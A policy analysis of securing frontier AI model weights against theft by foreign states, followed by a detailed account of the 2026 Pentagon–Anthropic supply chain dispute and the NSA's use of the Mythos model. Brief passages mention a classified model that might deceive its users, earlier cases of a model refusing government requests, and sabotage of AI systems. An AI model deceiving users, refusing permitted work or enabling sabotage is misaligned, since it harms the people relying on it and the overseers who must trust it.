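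Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the riskiest models to report a theft of model weights to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The government could then warn other companies about the same attackers. The requirement would not help with thefts that companies fail to notice.

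The draft Great American AI Act is the broadest of these proposals. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it would require outside audits of the largest developers twice a year, fine those that broke its rules up to $1 million a day, and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* adds that it would give CAISI $100 million a year, but that the centre's security standards would be voluntary. If Congress later made a security level compulsory and attached the same fine, a company that failed to meet it would pay at most $365 million a year. That is about an eighth of what the security programme in the earlier example cost, so the fine might not persuade a company to spend more on security.

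### A project under state direction

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that he expects companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at nearly all mental work, within a few years. He expects foreign intelligence services would then make stealing it their first priority. An unnamed security expert told him that China would probably still get the model's weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10 per cent.

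In his account, only the state can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, defend data centres with military-grade force and draw on the NSA's knowledge of attacks. Researchers would work in SCIFs under constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it could be run.

In *IV. The Project*, from Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that ordinary regulation would fail because he expects AI to start improving AI so fast that the situation changes every week, while officials take years to write a standard. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies will merge their efforts under national security officials, with money from Congress. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The companies need not be nationalised, since they could work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed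 Martin do.

The comparison with Boeing weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that security alone is enough to require a state project. The government already subjects private contractors to clearances, guarded rooms and prison sentences for leaks without directing all their research. Congress could extend those rules to AI companies. His other main reason is that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. That is a better argument for state direction, but it concerns who controls AI and would apply even if nobody could steal it.

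Jason Ross Arnold, who compared AI laboratories to nuclear facilities, proposes regulation rather than a government project. He says rules that only make companies disclose their plans can't keep out Chinese spies, so he wants much stricter rules, with tiers based on abilities such as acting alone and planning strategically. Low-risk models would be left unregulated, and the intermediate tier would require safety tests and secrecy for some assets. At the highest tier, the state would treat both the models and the methods for building them as official secrets.

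Arnold takes some of his evidence from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the company Gladstone AI, whose investigators spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and former state hackers. The report describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could disable a data centre, and Chinese components that could contain backdoors. It also concludes that a national project would be hard to secure, because a government data centre would buy many of the same parts as a private one, and moving that production to the United States would take years.

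Belfield prefers a project that the United States would run with its allies and the companies, beginning with a pilot and growing if the pilot worked. Consolidating the largest training runs would leave fewer sites to defend, and sharing control among several governments might make the project more legitimate. But a theft from the shared site could expose every member's best work, and each additional government would bring its own staff and vetting standards.

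Centralizing AI development would create other dangers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under direct government control and proposes seven features to make it safer.

### Testing the shared premises

Despite their differences, these writers all argue that foreign states will try to steal the best AI, and that the government can stop them but companies can't. They think the country should start before the danger is obvious, because secure buildings and chips take years to prepare.

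The agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence because their sources overlap. Sella Nevo led RAND's report, wrote the plan for a sprint and is a senior author of the 2026 agenda. Aschenbrenner and Belfield both rely on the RAND report for their account of what strong security requires. If RAND's experts misjudged the strongest attackers, most of these proposals contain the same mistake.

The evidence that states will try to steal AI secrets is strong. They have already gone after comparable secrets, such as military aircraft designs, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted consistently reported that states were targeting American AI. It is less clear how hard states are trying. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China was not yet using its most extreme methods, because its leaders did not fully appreciate AI's importance. Distillation also gives China a cheaper way to get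 part of what it wants. The public cannot find out whether an operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion is already under way against an AI company or is still years off.

The second premise confuses what companies cannot do with what they have not done. Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching SL3 takes about a year, yet Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly not fully reached it by December 2026, more than two years after RAND described it. Aschenbrenner himself points out that some trading firms manage to keep secrets that a rival could learn in an hour's conversation. Companies therefore need pressure to reach SL3 and SL4 more than they need help. The premise is much stronger for SL5, because a planted employee or a secret flaw may defeat the defenses of even a company that spends freely.

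Whether the government can do better depends on the task. Agencies have lost clearance files and hacking tools, and Aschenbrenner admits that their record is imperfect. His preferred precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It had isolated sites, armed guards, censored mail and strict limits on what each worker could know, and it kept its work secret from Germany and Japan. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom Britain had cleared and sent to Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was closely based on it. An allied AI project would face the same risk from people vetted by another government.

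This history weakens the case for moving all the weights and researchers into a state project. It is less of a problem for Nevo's plan, because a company that accepts warnings, background checks and mock attacks can also keep its own defences.

The last premise, that delay is harmful, depends on uncertain timetables. If SL5 takes at least five years, a programme that began in 2026 would finish in 2031 or later. The SL5 Task Force has an earlier target of 2028 or 2029, but only for being ready to adopt the standard. Aschenbrenner's dates are earlier still. A government that waited for proof of danger would almost certainly be late on any of these timetables.

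However, a large secure data centre built too early would hold outdated chips and might not suit the way companies train models by the time they needed it. This favours starting with a feasibility study and a few pilots, as Nevo proposes. They would cost far less than tens of billions of dollars, and the full-scale sites would need both anyway. Work on secure chips also needs to start early.

### The case for leaving companies alone

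According to Arnold's summary, supporters of light regulation think companies already have good reasons to guard their models and avoid disasters. They also think export controls slow China by denying it chips, and that American companies can stay ahead if officials let them work quickly. The Trump administration largely takes this position. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), a draft of the June executive order would have given agencies up to 90 days with certain models before release. The final version cut this to 30 days and ruled out compulsory licences.

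There are good reasons for this caution. Officials write rules slowly while attackers change their methods quickly, and paperwork leaves security staff less time to look for intruders. A licensing agency would also gain power over a handful of companies that governments might wish to punish or favour for reasons unrelated to security, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Describing the attacker in a rule, as nuclear regulators do, would reduce the problem of outdated rules but not the risk that governments misuse this power.

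The light-touch view is weaker in its claim about incentives. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) thinks that existing incentives might take companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, offers a rough guess that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Even if it took a tenth, a company would struggle to justify the expense to investors if its rivals did not spend the same. The light-touch view is most convincing for protections that also keep out competitors and criminals.

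Some rules, such as a duty to report stolen models, are compatible with this view. Companies would still be free to choose their own defences, and the government would learn from the reports whether that freedom was working.

### Secrets that don't last

Another objection is that theft is likely, but preventing it might not change much. If rivals can discover the same methods independently within months, a costly security programme protects only a short lead. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discusses a hypothetical leading company that has secured itself against the strongest states. It argues that if AGI comes soon, other Western companies, and perhaps Chinese ones, would very likely build their own within a year.

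The value of security depends on how theft compares with rediscovery. Suppose that rivals would take *R* months on average to discover a secret themselves and *T* months to steal it, and that each could happen at any time at a constant rate. The secret would then last on average

1 ÷ (1/*R* + 1/*T*) months

| Average time to rediscovery | Secret lasts if theft takes 3 months on average | If theft takes 6 months | If theft is impossible |
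|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.7 months | 4.8 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 2.4 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 2 months | 3 months |

Stopping theft completely extends a secret's life by more than 21 months if rivals need two years to rediscover the method, but by only six weeks if they need three months. Halving the rate of theft adds about two months at most in any of these cases. The objection is therefore strong against expensive security that stops only some theft, and against protecting ideas that many people are close to finding.

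Protecting each discovery for only a few extra months could still keep a company a few months ahead for years, because it keeps making new ones. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. He also expected American companies to pull far ahead once they stopped publishing their methods, but by late 2026 Chinese models were usually only six to 12 months behind American ones. Rediscovery, distillation and theft could each explain the small gap, and public evidence isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

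Aschenbrenner says security would be worthwhile even if it slowed American research by 10 per cent, because making 90 per cent of the progress and keeping it secret is better than making all of it and having it stolen. But few thefts would take everything. A 10 per cent slowdown over two years would set American research back by about ten weeks, so security would increase the country's lead only if theft would otherwise have advanced its rivals by more than that. This is plausible if the thieves take the weights of a model that can do research, but doubtful if they take a method that a Chinese company was about to discover.

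The Apollo Research essay still argues for better security at companies, because it limits how many groups get a dangerous model. A foreign intelligence service that steals one would probably try to keep it from terrorists, whereas a criminal might sell it to anyone. Sabotage can also cause a disaster however short the lead is, and the author thinks it would be much easier than theft against a reasonably secure company. But the essay does not favour leaving companies alone, because the author thinks that if several of them reach AGI within a year, little short of strong US government intervention would stop the technology from spreading.

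### Races and secrecy

Some critics fear that treating AI as a military secret will create the race that supporters of secrecy say they want to win. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls his account "performative" because describing AI as a contest between nations encourages governments to behave as if it were one. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about AI's progress and military value but argues that a state takeover doesn't have to follow.

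Both criticisms apply more strongly to a national project than to better security at existing companies. A rival country has little reason to object when an American company limits access to its weights. It might well react to a merger of all the leading companies under military control by starting its own project or trying to sabotage the American one. Secrecy could add to the danger by hiding how far each side has got. In the late 1950s, many American politicians feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist, which encouraged the United States to build more of its own.

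Strict security can also hide dangers at home. A researcher who finds that a classified model deceives its users might not be free to tell the public or even a colleague in another compartment. The Apollo Research essay argues that strong security would slow both safety and capabilities research, perhaps safety more. Much safety research involves running many experiments on the newest model, which is difficult when each one needs approval and researchers can't take large amounts of data out.

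Companies and governments can reduce this problem by keeping model weights and training methods secret while sharing safety test results, since a thief gains little from learning only that a model failed a test. Arnold, who has written about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, still wants state secrecy for the riskiest models. His plan would be safer if the law required officials to publish safety test results and protected employees who reported dangers. Neither measure would help with findings that also serve as instructions, such as a new way to break encryption.

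### What Washington has taken up

The government has mostly adopted the cheap proposals. Congress has told the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft, and has required a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. The SL5 Task Force has adopted the goal of making SL5 available before anyone needs it. There is no public sign of a government-owned SL5 data centre, or of quarterly mock attacks by intelligence agencies on AI companies. The government prosecuted Linwei Ding for stealing from Google, but it has not published a policy on how it would respond if a state stole a model.

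The bills on reviews and reporting had not become law as of the latest reports, and any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. One of them, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

No comparable legislation supports state direction, but the government has already intervened without it. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw public access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month and reserved the right to reconsider.

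## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The export controls of June 2026 were Anthropic's second clash with the Trump administration that year. In the first, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after they disagreed over how the military could use Claude. At the time, the department was buying Anthropic's models, had granted its security clearance and wrote the rules for its defence work. The dispute shows what the government may do to an AI company that refuses it something, although it did not involve theft.

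### Two limits on use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It used a special version, Claude Gov, under looser rules than those for ordinary customers. The rules allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without a human decision. Both limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

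That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop them. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, pointed out that the second threat would have treated the company as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

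Dario Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The main events since then, from the order and from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, are these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the designation |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth signs the designation and notifies Anthropic |
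| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and in Washington |
| 26 March | Lin, in San Francisco, suspends the measures before her |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend a parallel designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon, two to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks that court to rehear the case |

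In his announcement, Hegseth told military contractors that they could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence, but he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Civilian agencies began blocking Claude the same day. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

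### The case each side made

Michael set out the Pentagon's security argument in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations and had questioned the use of its technology in one of them. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. In public, Hegseth appealed to democracy, saying that the president and the American people, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces fight.

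Amodei's emails to Michael argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that kill on their own, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled a kind of surveillance of Americans that existing law had not anticipated. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael mentioned, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

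According to Michael, Anthropic had said that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either limit. If so, a commander would have good reason to choose another supplier. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. These concerns justify buying from another supplier, which Anthropic accepted, but they don't justify making a contractor stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

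### Two laws, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The law at issue in Lin's court covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit that description, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The company had no chance to respond before the government acted. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Lin thought Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the Pentagon's misunderstanding of how Claude works.

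The Washington judges applied a 2018 procurement law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, whatever its motives. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court relied instead on the company's control of training and updates, and on earlier cases of a model refusing government requests.

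Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Lin's account of the facts is more convincing. The government conceded to her that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It also said it feared secret changes to the model regardless of what the contract allowed, so Anthropic might have remained under suspicion even if it had given in. The majority's reading of the other law is harder to dismiss, but it could apply to almost any AI developer. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the judges took "otherwise manipulate" to include arranging or controlling a product. Every developer of a language model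 decides what the model will refuse to do. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

On 18 November the government asked the full court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had announced no decision by late November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, though the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

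Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has tested that figure. It still raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, according to the Romanian report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, from Adevărul. A younger company that earned most of its money from defence contractors might not have survived the six months it took to get Lin's final ruling, and would have had a strong reason to accept Hegseth's terms.

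### Mythos at the NSA

During the legal dispute, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos, another Anthropic model, for hacking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. The agency could use Mythos to break into networks in China or Iran. It isn't clear whether the engineers take part in live operations. The ban on Anthropic's products did not cover this work.

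Lin cited the government's wider interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. But a department can reasonably accept a risk in one setting and not in another. Specialists at the NSA can check a flaw that Mythos finds before they use it, whereas a soldier may have no time to check an answer in battle. Michael made a similar distinction in May, when he called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Still, this explanation doesn't fit the memo's language well, because a department that thought a supplier truly hostile would be unlikely to invite the supplier's engineers into its most secretive agency.

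Anthropic's two limits do not cover hacking foreign networks, so the company was not breaking its own rules. The arrangement suggests that Anthropic had some bargaining power because the NSA wanted a model few others could supply. A company with an ordinary model would have had less protection.

### What the government could withdraw

The Pentagon's main leverage over Anthropic in February was its power as a customer. If the proposals for a national security effort had been in force, it would have had several other kinds of leverage.

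| Government help | How officials could use it in a dispute | What the company would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance and accredited rooms | Suspend the clearance, or end it when no contract requires it | The walls, locks and alarms |
| Staff clearances | Suspend them, or let them lapse with the contract | The staff, without the government's continuous checks |
| Threat warnings | Send fewer, or none | Its own monitoring, and perhaps no idea that anything had changed |
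| NSA protective services | End them with the Pentagon contract | Commercial services |
| A government-owned data centre | Restrict entry or delay new work | Any copies of the weights held elsewhere |

The government has already used clearances this way once. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because one of its executives, Chris Krebs, had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election while head of CISA. Krebs resigned about a week later. Anthropic spent 18 months getting its clearance, and officials could suspend it in a day.

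Warnings are the easiest form of help to withdraw, because officials already decide case by case whether to give them. A company that hears nothing can't tell whether there is nothing to report or officials are withholding warnings because it has fallen out of favour. Even if officials made no threat, an executive who depended on warnings might avoid arguing with them for fear of losing that help.

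This pressure may have a limit, because withdrawing government help could hurt the public more than the company. In the invented example used earlier, a theft costs the company $5 billion and everyone else $100 billion. If government help lowered the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 4, withdrawing it would raise the company's expected loss by $0.3 billion a year and everyone else's by $6 billion. The prospect of harming the public they are meant to protect should make officials hesitate, but in February they banned a product that their own forces relied on.

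Congress could forbid agencies to use security help as a bargaining tool. The law might require agencies to warn a frontier company on the same terms whether or not it sells to the government. It might also require someone outside the purchasing office to decide on clearances and give written reasons for withdrawing one. Today a facility clearance normally requires a need for classified information, so Congress would also have to accept protecting the company's own models as a sufficient reason for one.

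Only parts of this have a working precedent. CISA offers free scans for security flaws to utilities and other organisations that sell nothing to the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not authorise agencies to require a company to share threat information as a condition of getting a contract or receiving warnings. But even while in force, the Act doesn't prevent an agency from withholding warnings during a contract dispute.

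### Concentration of power

A government that guarded the best models and vetted the people who built them would be well placed to decide how the models are used. That makes the two uses Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, especially worrying. Both would let a small group of leaders do things that now require the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, some of whom might refuse.

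Hegseth's objection to unelected executives setting limits still has merit. Amodei's limits might be wise, but voters can't remove him, and another company's chief executive could choose different ones. It would be better for Congress to set them, and a law on domestic surveillance would bind every supplier equally. Until Congress acts, however, a company's refusal is one of the few checks available, and government control of the company's security could weaken that check.

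Putting a civilian agency in charge of security help would keep that help separate from the officials who buy weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, sets security rules for reactors but doesn't buy their electricity. In 1987, Congress also put a civilian agency, now called NIST, in charge of security standards for unclassified federal computers, partly to limit the NSA's influence. That separation was incomplete. In 2014, NIST withdrew a method for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it.

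A civilian agency can protect a company from the military but not necessarily from the president. The day after Trump's post in February, even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, and the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services also cut off access without waiting for a court to rule. To resist the president, a civilian agency would need duties written into law and leaders whom he could not easily dismiss. CAISI, the agency most likely to take on this work, has neither.

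Court review has the strongest precedent because Anthropic used it. Seventeen days after the company sued, Judge Lin suspended the measures that were before her. The Washington court was more cautious in April, when it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. Judges are even more reluctant to intervene over security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that such decisions belong mainly to the executive. A court also needs a decision to review, and if an agency just stops passing on warnings, there is little for a judge to overturn.

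### Secrecy and outside evaluators

Moving AI work into classified settings would also make it harder for independent researchers to learn how the models behave. This is already true of Claude Gov. According to the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and cloud providers test each version before use, but Anthropic neither supervises the tests nor sees the department's prompts. If the model makes a serious mistake in a classified operation, Anthropic may never find out. ExecutiveGov reports that the government's voluntary testing programme, which also relies on classified methods, excludes models with publicly available weights, the ones outsiders can most easily examine.

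One remedy is to give outside evaluators clearances and let them publish a summary of their findings. Jason, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government on secret technology since 1960 and publishes some of its reports. But such groups depend on officials' goodwill. The Pentagon ended its main contract with Jason in 2019, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had to take over. AI evaluators would be less vulnerable if Congress funded them for several years at a time and they had a legal right to publish after a review limited to removing secrets. They would also need access to the model as its government customers use it, because tests of the commercial version could miss problems in the government version.

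### Whether allies can trust the companies

The June export controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew the two models from everyone because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. A hospital or ministry that had built its cyber defences around the models would have had to find replacements for the models at once.

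Anthropic's work for the NSA gives allies another reason for doubt, because the company is helping an intelligence agency attack some foreign networks while asking other foreign governments to trust it with their data. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has passed customers' data to the agency, and American law could compel other American cloud companies to hand over data too. But suspicion alone can lose a company business. In 2014 the German government ended a contract with the American telephone company Verizon after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance.

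Britain has tried letting security-cleared evaluators inspect a foreign supplier. From 2010 the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where cleared staff examined its telephone equipment. A board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre later oversaw the work, and in 2019 it publicly reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering. The inspections worked, but they could not guarantee supply. In 2020 Britain ordered Huawei equipment removed from its 5G networks after American sanctions cut the company off from important chips.

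An allied inspection of Claude would have the same limitation. It might find a backdoor, but it couldn't rule out another order from Washington. To address that risk, Woodward and Rogoyski propose negotiated guarantees of access. Britain and the United States already evaluate some models together. In July 2026 their AI institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Extending these joint evaluations to American models used by allied governments would be a modest step, although the two countries would have to agree on how much to tell other allies.

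### Independence after a theft

Supporters of government help can reply that a company also loses independence when a foreign state steals its model weights. A foreign intelligence service with Claude's weights could use the model for surveillance or autonomous weapons, regardless of Anthropic's usage policies. If it had also recruited employees, it could pressure them or sabotage later models. Anthropic was able to argue with the Pentagon in public and win in one court, but it could not recover stolen weights by suing a foreign intelligence service.

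The reply is a good argument against refusing all help, but the two dangers differ. A foreign thief gets a copy of the model, but the company can still run its own. The US government can ban the company's products, stop its exports and perhaps compel it to work. Giving in to Washington would also remove the limits for the government with the most power over Americans, while a theft removes them for a foreign state.

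The government help that best protects a company from both foreign theft and pressure by its own government is help that leaves the company secure even if it is withdrawn. If the government stopped sending warnings about compromised suppliers, the company could still use those it had already received, and any flaws it had fixed after a government team's mock attack would stay fixed. If a company moved its only copy of the weights into a government-owned building, a foreign state would find them much harder to steal, but the company would have little chance of resisting a government ultimatum with a three-day deadline.
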